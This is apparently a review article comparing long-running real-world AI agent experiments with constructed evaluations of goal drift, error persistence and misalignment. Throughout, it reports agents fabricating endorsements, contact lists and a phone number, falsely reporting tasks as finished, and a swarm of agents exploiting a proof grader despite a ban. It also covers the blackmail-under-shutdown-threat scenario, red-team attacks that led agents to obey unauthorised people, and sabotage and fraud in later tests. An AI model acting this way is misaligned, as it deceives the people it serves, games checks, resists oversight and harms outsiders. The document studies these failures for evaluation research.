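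Forgetting the decision or failing to follow it both fit better than goal drift, because Claudius had been giving discounts until it announced it would stop, so it had no long period of discipline to drift from. Checking whether the decision was in the model's context when it next handed out a code would distinguish the two explanations, but Anthropic does not report this.

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) does call a similar case goal drift. Over three weeks, customers persuaded a Claude vending agent to cut its prices to zero, give away stock and buy a live fish, until the business went broke. The change was at least gradual. But the paper's definition covers any agent that keeps working towards its goal while its decisions move away from that goal, so it would also include an agent that customers had simply conned.

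### Tempting a fund manager

Arike and colleagues built a test in which the right action is always known. An agent manages a simulated investment fund, and its system prompt tells it either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invests in. The stocks fall into two groups, each serving only one goal. Each step represents one trading quarter. News stories and emails from unhappy stakeholders push the agent towards the other goal but contain no instruction to switch.

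To calculate the drift score, the researchers measure the share of its budget that the agent puts into the right stocks without pressure, then subtract the share it puts there under pressure. They count negative results as zero. An agent that invests 80% correctly without pressure and 60% under pressure scores 0.2. An agent that picks stocks equally badly in both runs scores zero, so the comparison removes much of the plain incompetence that makes Claudius hard to interpret. The researchers repeated each comparison with 20 random seeds.

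The four models tested are now long out of date. When the prompt merely stated the goal, scores after 30 quarters ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 for emissions. Reminding the agent that this was its "one and only goal", to be pursued with its whole budget, reduced drift significantly in every model. Part of the original drift may therefore have been a reasonable reading of a loose instruction. A human fund manager might also adjust after hearing from worried pension funds.

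A second design is closer to o3's situation. The agent temporarily pursues the opposite goal for up to 64 quarters, then has to notice when to switch back. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never showed drift in its purchases in 240 runs, though it was slightly slow to sell old stocks in the hardest conditions. The other models also had more trouble selling the old stocks than buying the right new ones. Similarly, o3 added the new goal to its notes but kept the old to-do items.

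Arike and colleagues then changed parts of the history to find out why the agents drifted. When they replaced the first phase with a single repeated token of the same total length, drift mostly fell well below its original level, so distance from the instruction was not the main cause. When they replaced the agent's earlier actions with random strings, drift grew with the number of these examples. This suggests that agents copy the pattern of their own past behaviour, even when it is meaningless. The researchers call the evidence only suggestive because most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

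### Newer models in constructed tests

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the fund test with newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Every model except the older GPT-4o mini kept to the profit goal for all 30 steps, apart from minor fluctuations.

The newer models did worse when they took over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction. The reasoning versions of Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini usually identified the right goal but struggled to act on it, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently recovered. All these takeovers began from the same GPT-4o mini run, so the ten repetitions show how much the successors varied, but not whether a different drifted run would have misled them as badly.

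In another experiment, the researchers let a model pursue profit for 15 steps, then changed its system prompt to require lower emissions without announcing the change. Qwen and the standard version of Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. This again resembles o3's week, when the prompt contained a new goal and the history was full of the old one, except that o3 also received an announcement and a reminder.

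The results depended on the setting. In a simulated emergency room, where the instruction was to put insured patients first and the pressure was to treat the sickest first, most models recovered well after a takeover. (An agent that "drifts" here is behaving better by most people's standards, which is a useful reminder that the score measures obedience to the prompt.)

In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) found that coding agents more readily abandoned rules that conflicted with values such as security. They gave the agents 12 tasks in random order, a rule to follow, and code comments that argued against the rule. When the rule told GPT-5 mini to skip a security check for speed, its violation rate rose to 100% by the ninth task. When the rule and the comments were reversed, it showed little drift. Some agents also broke a rule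 when there were no comments arguing against it, but a second check found no sign that they had planned to, so the researchers suspect simple failure in those cases.

The most recent evidence comes from *3D GameDev Arena* (Bai, Jian and colleagues, 2026), in which agents built browser games from a written specification. The median build took between 2.6 and 7.9 hours, depending on the agent. A language model reviewed steps from each quarter of the logs and judged that between 96% and 100% still served the task for GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3. Kimi K3's worst quarter on the largest games was the first, whereas drift would make later quarters worse.

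Sol followed its original plan less closely towards the end of the largest builds, but nearly all of this work still served the game, and the scope had typically grown with approval. Even so, the best agent's games scored only 64.7 out of 100 on functional tests. These agents fell well short of their goal but kept working towards it. Readers of the Village's weekly summaries often can't tell whether an agent has drifted from its goal or just failed to reach it. Staying on the goal was also easier for these agents because the test included nothing designed to draw them away from it.

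### How the two kinds of evidence compare

| Evidence | Length | Pull away from the goal | How one knows the agent left it | What the researchers varied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3's games week | About 15 hours over five days, after four months in the Village | Its own notes and unfinished work | People read the log | Nothing, apart from one reminder |
| Claudius | About a month | Customers who wanted discounts | People read the log and the accounts | Nothing that isolates a cause |
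| Arike and colleagues | Up to 74 simulated quarters | Scripted messages, or an earlier goal | Money in the wrong stocks | Prompt, pressure, history, model |
| Menon and colleagues | Up to 52 steps | The same, plus another model's history | Wrong stocks, or patients in the wrong order | Prompt, history, setting, model |
| Saebo and colleagues | 12 coding tasks | Comments in the code | A pattern in the finished code | Rule, direction of pressure, model |
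| Bai and colleagues | Hours, about 1,000 model calls | None by design | A model judges sampled steps | Task and agent |

The difference in length is smaller than it looks. o3 averaged about 130 computer actions an hour during its time in the Village. At that rate, it would have taken about 2,000 actions during the week of the games contest. The longest build in Bai and colleagues' test took 14,407 model calls. But each build started from an empty folder, whereas o3 started the games contest with four months of notes about other goals.

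Because of that history, the Village runs revealed something the tests had not. A spreadsheet's sharing settings distracted o3 from playing computer games, even after a direct reminder. Test designers would probably not have thought to try that distraction, and few would have expected the reminder to fail. The weeks-long runs have therefore shown agents failing to switch goals more clearly than they have shown agents slowly drifting from one. Arike and colleagues had produced a small version of that failure three months earlier, but they had to assign the old goal themselves, while o3's came from work the agents had chosen on their holiday.

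The constructed tests showed that a clearer prompt removes part of the apparent drift, that a long context does little harm by itself, and that a bad history that misleads one model may not affect another. Nobody could have learned these things from o3's log. However, the reassuring figures for current models come from runs of a few hours with one clear goal, so they are weak evidence about an agent that has accumulated old goals over months.

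## Do agents' errors last and spread over long runs?

The old to-do items that drew o3 back to its spreadsheet were at least accurate when o3 wrote them. In error persistence, the agent's notes are wrong from the start. In AI Village, as Binksmith explains in *How the AI Village works*, each new note goes at the end of the agent's memory file. Once the file passes a length limit, the agent has to rewrite it to be shorter. An error can survive this process as follows:

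1. The agent gets something wrong. It may invent a document, or misjudge why a button did not respond.
2. When it next updates its notes, it records the error as a plain statement, often without the evidence or any doubt it had.
3. A new session starts with those notes in the prompt. The model has little else to go on about earlier events, so it treats the statement as fact.
4. It acts on the statement, for example by searching for the document.
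5. The search leaves messages, files and more notes, which later sessions treat as confirmation.

Kozobarich observed that Village agents often catch a mistake within a session, while they can still check it against their recent actions. After enough rounds of summarising, only the conclusion is left.

Errors can also grow. Some agents pitched the charity Heifer International a website that checks whether people are eligible for benefits, and got a polite, probably automated rejection. They recorded the reply as "social proof" that the site was useful. By the end of the campaign, they were telling people that Heifer's teams were using it to check more than 100 million potential beneficiaries.

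### The contact list that never existed

In May and June 2025, four Village agents were organising a public reading of a story they had written. AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap* describes how o3 invented a mailing list of 93 people and told Claude 3.7 Sonnet to look it up. Sonnet took this as an instruction to create a file for the list and made an empty one called "RESONANCE-Mailing-List-Export-93", so the false claim now had a matching file.

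All four agents then spent four days trying to recover the list, although several people repeatedly told them it had never existed. Claude Opus 4 tried to rebuild it from its own mailbox and ended up with the addresses of the other agents and the project's helpdesk. According to the AI-written summary in AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person*, o3 reported hashes (fingerprints computed from a file's contents) for files that were not there.

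Tekofsky estimates that every agent lost more than eight hours. The Village ran for two hours a day then, so this was roughly four full days of work.

The agents could not tell by searching whether the file was lost or had never existed, because the search would fail either way. Kozobarich describes a similar incident, possibly the same one, in which agents took a human correction for gaslighting. They had logs of themselves searching for a document and discussing it, and they treated those logs as evidence that the document was real. One agent later wrote in a history that they "chose to trust their collective experience over official pronouncements".

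An error may end much sooner if the agent can check it against something definite. In November 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 read another agent's message about a comment on that agent's blog and thought the comment was on its own blog. *The Best Lack All Conviction* reports that Sonnet went to answer the comment, could not find it on its own blog, and reported the discrepancy 13 minutes after its first message.

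Not everything lasted in the agents' memory as the list did. Gemini 2.5 Pro made artwork for the same event, never shared it and forgot about it. AI Digest's staff do not know why some information persists. One speculative explanation is that an unfinished search produces a new to-do item at every update, while a finished picture does not.

### Gemini's broken buttons

Gemini 2.5 Pro's trouble in the merchandise contest lasted about two weeks. The Village's staff published Gemini's own account, *I'm Gemini. I sold T-shirts. It was weirder than I expected*, with corrections. According to that account, a "Publish" button did not respond, a drawing program opened whenever Gemini tried to proceed, and its files, terminal and browser failed in turn. On day 99 of the Village, Gemini published "A Desperate Message from a Trapped AI". It had already emailed the helpdesk, but it ignored the reply.

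The next day, a human found that Gemini had been clicking in the wrong places because it was misusing the tool that gives a button's coordinates. Most of the other "bugs" were also misclicks or wrongly completed fields. Gemini's belief that the system was buggy had some basis, since the scaffold's terminal had been faulty at one point. But Gemini was less helpless than it claimed. It had a store 13 days before the contest ended, uploaded its T-shirt five days before the end, and made four sales.

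Later events suggest that Gemini's notes, the usual explanation for why it expected bugs, are only part of the cause. In 2026 Gemini wrote a "Hostile Environment Manifesto" about an intelligent adversary inside its computer. AI Village's *Saving Gemini* reports that the other agents talked it out of this belief in nine minutes, and that the full correction was still in its memory a week later. Gemini stopped fighting the adversary but went back to blaming bugs for its misclicks. In November, the AI-written profile in AI Digest's *Gemini 2.5 Pro* described it as still blaming its tools before checking them.

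If the belief had lasted only because of old notes, a correction in the notes should have helped more. Gemini may instead have made the same mistake afresh each time, because it often misclicks and cannot easily tell that it has. The error could then have recurred for months without being stored. Binksmith gives some support for this explanation, reporting that the operators add a reminder about finding a button's coordinates to the instructions of Gemini agents in particular, to prevent mistakes they kept making.

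Gemini may also have had the correction in its notes but not acted on it. AI Digest's *Improve your memory!* describes a case of this from a day the agents spent improving their memories. Claude Opus 4.7 noticed that it had sent duplicate messages even though its notes contained a rule to check for messages it had already sent, and it concluded that "rules in memory don't run themselves".

Other agents also blamed the software. During the debate week of September 2025, 48% of the bugs agents reported could not be reproduced, according to AI Digest's AI-written timeline. Tekofsky says that Gemini's complaints led other agents to doubt their own computers. But if about half of the reported bugs were reproducible, it was sometimes reasonable to suspect the software.

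### A hundred agents and one exploit

Google DeepMind's 2026 case study of cheating in a swarm of research agents shows how fast a bad practice can spread through a shared record. Clark reports in *Import AI 472* that a hundred agents, all running Gemini 3.1 Pro, had to prove 71 mathematical statements, from simple exercises to open conjectures. They had a bulletin board, private messages and a library that automatically published every proof the grading program accepted. Their prompt forbade cheating and warned that any cheat would be detected and earn no credit.

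After 57 minutes, the agents had correctly solved 37 problems. Then one agent found that it could get a trivial proof past the grader by overriding the notation. The trick spread through the library and later through messages, and within 27 minutes the swarm had "solved" the other 34. The researchers sorted the agents into four groups:

| Group | Share of agents |
|---|---|
| Used the exploit without hesitation | 9% |
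| Hesitated, then used it | 5% |
| Refused and raised the alarm | 24% |
| Never learned of it | 62% |

So 14 agents were enough to take every remaining problem. Some of them saw fake proofs enter the library and decided the warning in the prompt was a bluff. Others gave up on honest work because each problem disappeared from the pool once someone "solved" it.

More agents objected to the cheating than took part in it. One objector stopped working in protest, and several proposed technical fixes. But no one was monitoring the channel for reporting problems, and the agents could not remove a false proof from the library.

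The agents who copied the exploit were right that it worked, and the grader rewarded them for using it, whereas nothing rewarded the search for the contact list. The whole process took less than an hour and a half, so it is evidence about how errors spread rather than how long they last. Clark describes only one run, and all the agents shared a model, so the agents might divide differently in another run.

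### Planting errors in a model's context

A deployment cannot show how the agent would have done without the error. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) made that comparison with a very simple task in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave a model a list of many common words, each with a number. Each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

If a model gets each step right with a constant probability *p*, it completes *t* steps without a mistake with probability *p* to the power *t*. At 99% accuracy, it has an even chance of getting through about 69 steps. The models did worse than this formula predicts because their accuracy fell as the task went on. Even Qwen3-32B, the best model in this part of the study, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its attempts.

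To find out why, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with a history containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. More errors in the history led to lower accuracy, an effect they call self-conditioning. Very large models such as Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were nearly perfect after an error-free history, but they also got worse when the history contained errors. When Qwen3 models reasoned before answering, however, their accuracy stayed stable even if every earlier answer was wrong.

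That might suggest that reasoning models have solved the problem. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, found otherwise when they gave 11 reasoning models incorrect draft solutions to hard problems and told them to check each draft before writing their own solution. These are some of the results on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition:

| Model | 2024, no draft | 2024, one wrong draft | 2025, no draft | 2025, one wrong draft |
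|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 88.8% | 88.1% | 87.5% | 81.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.8% | 98.8% | 94.2% | 90.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 65.0% | 41.3% | 54.8% | 31.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9% | 17.5% | 51.9% | 18.8% |

The small drops for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro are uncertain because there were only 10 problems from 2024 and 13 from 2025, but the large drops for the open models are not. In a separate test on open models, telling the model that the draft was wrong did not restore its accuracy.

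The two studies differ in whether the model had to read the old material. Sinha and colleagues noticed that the reasoning models did not refer back to their earlier answers, and the task did not require them to. In Cheng and colleagues' study, the models had to read the bad draft. An agent that resumes work from its notes also has to read them, so its situation is closer to the second study.

### When the record and the world disagree

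Agents also change things outside their context. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of an agent's recorded history from the effect of the real state of its environment. In one task, the agent fills in a grid, such as a weekly plan of meals and venues. The researchers stopped 319 attempts after the agent had entered a wrong value. They edited the history, had GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 continue, and then checked up to three of the entries that still needed filling or correcting.

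A note that identified the mistake and gave the right value raised the share of correct entries to 66%, compared with 51% for an uninformative note. When the researchers rewrote the history so that the agent seemed to have entered the right value, while the grid still held the wrong one, the share fell from 50% to 44%. The correct answer was visible in both cases, but the rewritten history made the work look finished.

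A second task, which involved changes to a database, gave a similar result. When a change had not gone through, agents completed 28% of tasks if it was wrongly recorded as a success and 45% if it was recorded as a failure. When the change had gone through, they completed 49% if it was recorded as a success and 38% if it was recorded as a failure. This is good evidence for the middle of the chain, that fairly recent models rely on their records and that a false record leads them to act wrongly.

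The researchers created these mismatches deliberately, so the figures do not show how often they occur. But in the original attempts at the grid task, the agent declared itself finished 1,074 times, and in 393 of those cases the grid held a wrong value that the agent's record listed as successfully set.

Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, looked for naturally occurring errors in 2,518 agent runs. In software tasks, a step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. In computer-use tasks, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. After a first mistake, the agent solved the task in only 30.5% of runs, and in 38.5% it never noticed the mistake.

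A step that follows an error is more likely to come from a hard task, where errors are common anyway, so these figures do not prove that one error causes the next. They also do not explain an error that lasts two weeks. If the chance of an error depended only on whether the previous step was wrong, a string of wrong steps would last about 1.7 steps on average in the software tasks and 2.4 in the computer-use tasks.

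Agents working on software tasks overlooked their mistakes in 76% of cases but still solved 72% of the tasks, because failing tests and error messages exposed the problem. Computer-use agents usually detected that something was wrong but solved only 19% of theirs. Like them, Gemini detected that its clicks were failing, but the screen did not show why.

### Memory files, other agents and weeks of work

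Sinha and colleagues' task had no memory file, no other agents and no world to act on, but later studies have added some of these. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) compared ways of storing an agent's experience. Accuracy was 76.6% with the raw records, 50.0% when the model added summaries without changing old ones, and 43.2% when it kept rewriting its memory. Village agents append notes and occasionally rewrite them, so they risk losing accuracy in both ways.

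*Beyond the Shadows of Plato's Cave* (2026) gives a small example of a false memory overriding an agent's reasoning. The agent's memory wrongly linked the word "Tuesday" with doubling, so after working out that the answer to a problem was 61, it doubled it to 122. Kozobarich describes an experiment in which agents heard persuasive but false evidence in a group discussion and later adopted the false claims as memories.

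Each link in the chain therefore has some experimental support, but these studies test the links separately and over short periods. Pakhomov and colleagues, for instance, allowed 24 further steps, whereas Gemini had taken more than 350,000 computer actions by November 2026. An error has more chances to enter the notes over that many steps, but people and other agents also have more chances to correct it. The experiments do not show which effect is larger, or how much of Gemini's trouble came from its notes. Measuring the notes' effect would require running a second copy of Gemini without the bug reports.

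## What do real people and real institutions bring out that test designers do not?

The agents recorded the false claims about Heifer International in their notes and also emailed them to other charities. Some of those emails reached people who had nothing to do with AI Village.

A constructed evaluation includes only the people its designer puts in it. If an agent emails a simulated charity, a script or a second language model replies, and nobody loses any time. In a public experiment, the charity has its own priorities, the platform enforces its own rules, and the law applies even if nobody has thought about it. Anthropic gives this as part of its reason for running a real shop, saying that simulations such as Vending-Bench "only get you so far".

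Outsiders also help define what counts as a failure. A designer has to decide on the right answer before the test starts, but an outsider may object to something the designer would never have scored.

### Emails to strangers

In autumn 2025, the Village's operators asked the agents to reduce global poverty as much as they could and to create a popular daily puzzle game like Wordle. The agents built the benefits website and a clone of the New York Times game Connections, then promoted both by email. Tekofsky reports in *What Do We Tell the Humans?* that four Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails to charities and game journalists within two weeks. Most of the emails contained false statements.

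Heifer was the only charity that answered, and two of its representatives separately turned the agents down. Claude Sonnet 4.5 first called the refusal "social proof" and later told another charity that Heifer had tested the site's loading speed, although o3 had run that test. Claude Haiku 4.5 also claimed that one or two more charities were about to start using the site.

Sonnet's misreading can't explain all the false claims, because the agents also made them in emails about the puzzle game, where the misreading played no part. Most of the agents wrote accurate emails at first and started inventing things after five to ten. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote that many teachers were already using the game in class, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet made up testimonials. Haiku claimed that "major healthcare organizations nationwide" had deployed the game.

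GPT-5 sent only seven emails, and they also contained made-up endorsements. Gemini 2.5 Pro sent seven truthful ones, so Tekofsky half-jokingly called it the most honest agent in the Village. But if agents usually start making things up somewhere between the fifth and tenth email, seven emails are too few to show whether Gemini was more honest or just stopped early.

The agents had also invented most of the addresses, so only a few dozen emails reached anyone, which limited the damage from their other fabrications. A simulated mail system that accepted every address would have overstated the harm, and one with a fixed list of contacts would have hidden the invented addresses.

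When the Village's staff first looked into the emails, they found no sign that an agent had stated an intention to fabricate their contents. The false claims led the staff to search 109,000 summaries of the agents' reasoning for deliberate deception. Tekofsky reports that they found 64 cases in which an agent stated an intention to fabricate something and then did so.

### Customers who push

By the end of 2025, Claudius's shop had largely stopped having loss-making weeks, partly because Anthropic had improved the model, tools and prompts, and also because employees had begun to tire of pressing Claudius for discounts.

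Anthropic's solution was to give Claudius new customers, reporters in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom, who tested both the original setup and the improved one. As mentioned earlier, the vending agent cut its prices to zero and went broke there. Wilkins reports in *Anthropic's Advanced New AI Tries to Run Vending Machine* that it also ordered a PlayStation 5, and that the team in charge then ended the trial.

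The newsroom trial showed that the shop's profits in Anthropic's own offices are a poor guide to how it would do elsewhere. But reporters invited to find weaknesses aren't ordinary customers either, and the shop would probably do better in an average office than it did in the newsroom. Anthropic does not say how the two setups compared in the newsroom, so it is unclear how much the improvements helped against determined customers.

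Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) designed the study in *Agents of Chaos* solely to find weaknesses. They ran six agents on OpenClaw, the scaffold from the app experiment. Four used the open model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had its own virtual machine, email, persistent memory and access to a group chat. Each also had an owner, who had set it up and had authority over it. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers interacted with the agents, sometimes as ordinary users and sometimes as attackers.

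The paper describes eleven cases of failure. Agents obeyed people who had no authority over them, disclosed private information, damaged their own systems, wasted computing resources, and accepted false identities. Unsafe practices also spread from one agent to another. In several cases, an agent reported that it had finished a task when the state of its system showed that it had not. The paper also describes five attempts that did not succeed, including attempts at manipulation that the agents rejected.

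Many of these failures involve uncertainty about who may give the agent orders. That question comes up constantly when an owner, colleagues and strangers can all write to the same agent, but rarely in a benchmark where one user sets one task.

Shapira and colleagues did not try to estimate how often agents fail, because one counterexample is enough to show that a system is vulnerable. This reasoning works well for security flaws, since an attacker can try a successful method again. It is weaker for accidents such as Claudius's blazer, which nobody knows how to trigger. The study also provides little evidence about unattended agents, because people prompted most of the actions and the agents rarely took the initiative.

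### A law nobody had in mind

During the second phase of Project Vend, an Anthropic engineer asked Claudius to consider a contract for a large quantity of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. By then, Claudius had a manager, an agent called Seymour Cash, which responded enthusiastically and proposed 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound. If the January price was different, either the shop or the engineer would pay the other the difference.

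Another employee then told the agents about the Onion Futures Act of 1958, and Seymour cancelled the plan with an apology for its "initial overreach". Anthropic says that the Act bans exactly this kind of contract, but the Act's text is narrower. The ban, in *7 U.S.C. § 13-1* (2024), covers onion contracts "made on or subject to the rules of any board of trade", roughly an organised exchange. A private deal between an office shop and one of its customers may fall outside it, although other rules might still apply.

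The agents may therefore have agreed to a risky contract rather than an illegal one. It is clearer that neither asked whether the contract was legal before agreeing to it. Seymour also accepted the employee's correction with no reported check of the law. Now that someone has thought of onion futures, a designer could easily build a test around them, but would have to decide the right answer, which Anthropic's own account may have got wrong.

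Labour law also came up unexpectedly. When an employee claimed to have seen people taking items without paying, Claudius tried to hire that employee as its security officer for $10 an hour. The offer was well below California's minimum wage, and Claudius had no authority to hire anyone.

### Apple's forms and Apple's reviewers

The app experiment was the first in a series called CRUX, which Kapoor and colleagues set up to run open-world evaluations regularly. Many benchmarks already test whether agents can write code. The researchers wanted to know whether an agent could also handle the bureaucracy of releasing software, so they asked for only a simple app.

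Preparing the agent's computer and accounts took about eight hours of work and $50. The team then held two rehearsals, which stopped before submission to avoid burdening Apple's reviewers. In the real run, Apple approved the agent's breathing-exercise app without substantive objections.

The agent's work was impressive as a demonstration of capability. When it asked for help with its lost login details, a team member suggested reusing the ones it already had, and the agent then found a stored access key that let it continue without logging in. While it waited for Apple, it also began, without being told to, delegating the status checks to helper agents and keeping shorter notes, which cut its running cost from $35 to $3 an hour.

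The run did not show how the agent would respond to a rejection, because Apple never rejected its app. Apple's approval is weak evidence of quality, since the reviewers passed the useless sound switch and a badly formatted screenshot in the store listing.

Kapoor and colleagues still thought the result important enough to warn Apple's security team four weeks before they published it. The preparation only has to be done once, and each further app would be cheap to build and submit, so a spammer could submit a great many. It is unclear whether Apple would approve later apps as readily as the first.

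The agent's conduct in the run was less reassuring. It had asked about the login details, but it made up a phone number without saying so and gave it to Apple. The number was one reserved for use in fiction. The researchers say it is hard to predict whether the agent will ask or make something up, and two occasions are too few to find a pattern.

The team checked on the agent every day but found the invented number only later, when they read the logs. If they had scored only the outcome, they would have recorded a success.

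The researchers had given the agent several accounts but apparently no phone number to put on the form. In a constructed test, the designer normally supplies everything the task needs or leaves something out on purpose. Here, Apple's form created a gap that nobody had planned. The run also showed that Apple's reviewers approved an app with a fictional contact number, which a test with simulated reviewers could not have shown.

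### Could the operators have seen it coming?

Tekofsky writes that the Village's operators could have foreseen all of its oversight problems, but that it is hard to predict how severe a failure will be or what form it will take.

Some of these failures were predictable. Before the outreach campaigns began, o3 had invented its contact list and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had reported outreach emails for its store that it never sent. Such agents were likely to write false emails once they had a mail account and something to promote. Anthropic knew from the first phase of Project Vend that customers could talk Claudius into bad deals. And before *Agents of Chaos*, other researchers had found that language models struggle to judge which information to share with whom.

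The second part is harder to assess, because any failure looks unpredictable when described in enough detail. A lawyer could have predicted that an agent with the power to make contracts would eventually agree to one it should have refused, even though hardly anyone would have predicted onion futures. Making that prediction doesn't require running a shop, and it is precise enough to justify requiring human approval of contracts.

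The Village's operators learned something from watching the agents that they had not foreseen. Their November 2025 account of the 300 emails was mainly about whether the agents were telling the truth, and the agents kept their email accounts. On Christmas Day, the agents' goal was to do random acts of kindness, and Claude Opus 4.5 decided to thank Rob Pike, a co-creator of the programming language Go. Willison (2025) reconstructed the incident from the Village's logs in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"*. The agent found Pike's address in the public record of a code change, wrote six paragraphs of praise over several short sessions, and checked that the email had gone out.

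The email's praise was apparently accurate. Pike was furious and wrote that he could not remember the last time he had been so angry.

Willison argued that the November account had missed the main problem, which was that agents were sending unsolicited email to real people without human review. In his view, everyone already knew that agents make mistakes. Binksmith replied that the operators should probably have changed the agents' instructions during the poverty campaign, and that people had reacted more negatively than the team would have predicted.

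The operators knew that their agents emailed strangers but misjudged how much strangers would mind. A test that scored the emails for accuracy would probably have passed the email to Pike. His reaction is a single case, and a famous programmer's anger gets more attention than a charity worker's. Still, Tekofsky says some other recipients of the thank-you emails saw them as spam.

Observation can also help operators decide what to fix first. Anyone can list hundreds of things that an agent with a computer might do wrong, but the list gives little idea of which are urgent. When a team of agents tries to send 300 mostly false emails in two weeks, unsolicited email is an obvious priority.

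### People who never agreed to take part

Anthropic's employees, the reporters and the twenty researchers knew they were dealing with an experiment. The charities, Pike and some of the people who deal with Andon Labs' café in Stockholm had not agreed to take part in one.

Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, objects to what the cafe's AI manager, Mona, asked of the police and suppliers. Mona applied to the police for an outdoor seating permit with a sketch of a street it had never seen, and the police sent the application back for revision. When it made ordering mistakes, it often sent suppliers several emails with the subject "EMERGENCY". Willison considers this much worse than an unwanted thank-you note. He wants a human involved whenever an agent's action would affect people outside the experiment.

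Requiring human approval before emails are sent would hide how strangers react, which public experiments are good at revealing. But it would not have hidden most of what the outreach emails showed. Staff could have found the invented partnerships, testimonials and addresses in 300 unsent drafts, without taking up anyone else's time.

After the complaints at Christmas, the Village's operators told the agents not to send unsolicited emails. The later rule about asking for approval goes further. Willison at first thought disabling the agents' email accounts would be better, but then realised that agents with open internet access could register new ones, so they would need the instruction anyway.

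The operators have also intervened before any harm was done. When the agents recruited people for their own experiment, the operators stopped them from unintentionally misleading participants about payment and ethics board approval.

Kapoor and colleagues plan to monitor their agents more closely in future experiments. They suggest having a second agent read the first one's actions as they happen and flag anything unusual. Such a monitor could have caught the phone number before Apple received it, but only if it had questioned a plausible number on a routine form.

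## How well do constructed evaluations predict behaviour in real use?

Now that researchers have seen an agent invent a phone number, they could write a hundred forms that each ask for one detail the agent does not have, and count how often it makes something up. They could then repeat the test after telling the agent that it can ask questions without penalty, and see whether the count falls. Because they wrote the forms, they would know which details were false without searching a log, and Apple staff would not have to review the results.

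Constructed evaluations can also test situations that are too rare or too harmful to wait for. For example, nobody could responsibly give an agent a real company's email and real evidence of an executive's affair to see what it does.

The difficulty is getting from such a test back to ordinary use. How often a behaviour *b* occurs there depends on how often each situation *s* comes up and how often the agent shows the behaviour in that situation:

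P(*b*) = Σ P(*s*) × P(*b* | *s*), summed over all situations

A constructed evaluation estimates P(*b* | *s*), the probability of a behaviour in a given situation, for the few situations its designer picked. It doesn't measure P(*s*), how often those situations arise in real use, and its estimate of P(*b* | *s*) is off if the model acts differently because it recognises a test. An agent that misbehaves 96% of the time in a situation that arises once in a million tasks misbehaves much less overall than one that misbehaves 1% of the time in a situation that arises once in a hundred.

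### The blackmail scenario

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) is probably the best-known test of a rare and severe situation. A model managing email for a fictional company learned from the messages that an executive was having an affair and was going to shut the model down that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each tried to blackmail him in 96 of 100 runs, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 79.

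The method that gave a range of 2.5% to 100% for Claudius's single run gives 90% to 99% for 96 out of 100. That estimate is precise, but it applies only to this scene with this prompt.

The researchers could also change the scenario. When they removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict between the model's goal and the company's plans, no model tried blackmail. With the threat alone, some models did. In another version, they asked Claude Opus 4 to consider first whether it was in a test. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it stated that it was a test. Because the model's own statements determined the two groups, the comparison does not prove that the belief caused the difference, but the size of the gap suggests that it may have.

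Critics objected that the scene was contrived. The threat and the means of blackmail appeared side by side in the inbox, and the model had few other ways to protect its goal. Anthropic had also repeatedly revised some of its prompts to make its own models more likely to misbehave. The company conceded most of this and said it knew of no such behaviour in real deployments. It argued that researchers should look for such failures before businesses give agents this much access and autonomy.

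That is a good reason to run the experiment. It doesn't make 96% a forecast, and Anthropic did not present it as one.

The scenario also gave Anthropic a problem to fix. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude 4 was the first model family whose alignment Anthropic assessed during training, and that this behaviour was one of several problems it found. Anthropic then changed its training data and methods. The Jerusalem Post reports that the improvements have been consistent across later releases, although the company still treats the problem as open.

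Once a developer has trained a model against a known failure, a good score on the original scenario is harder to interpret, because the model may have become more trustworthy in general or only in similar scenarios. Testing it in new scenarios can help distinguish these possibilities. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes four further failures in frontier models acting as agents: sabotaging code, assisting fraud, mislabelling material and coaching whistleblowers. Fixing the original failure therefore did not settle how models behave in high-stakes situations, though researchers devised these scenarios too.

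### Benchmark scores err in both directions

Similar problems affect tests of ability. Kapoor and colleagues give several reasons why a benchmark score can be too high, besides developers training on the test. Keeping some tasks secret only partly helps, because the public training tasks may look very similar to the secret ones. Automatic grading can also pass work that a person would reject. For example, software maintainers would turn down many of the fixes that pass SWE-bench's tests. Some agents also find the answers online or exploit bugs in the grader.

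An average score also doesn't show how dependable an agent is. An agent that scores 80% might solve the same 80% of tasks every time, or it might solve each task 80% of the time. A shop owner could work around the first agent's weaknesses but wouldn't know when to check the second agent's work. In earlier work, several of the same researchers found that agents' reliability had improved much more slowly than their average accuracy.

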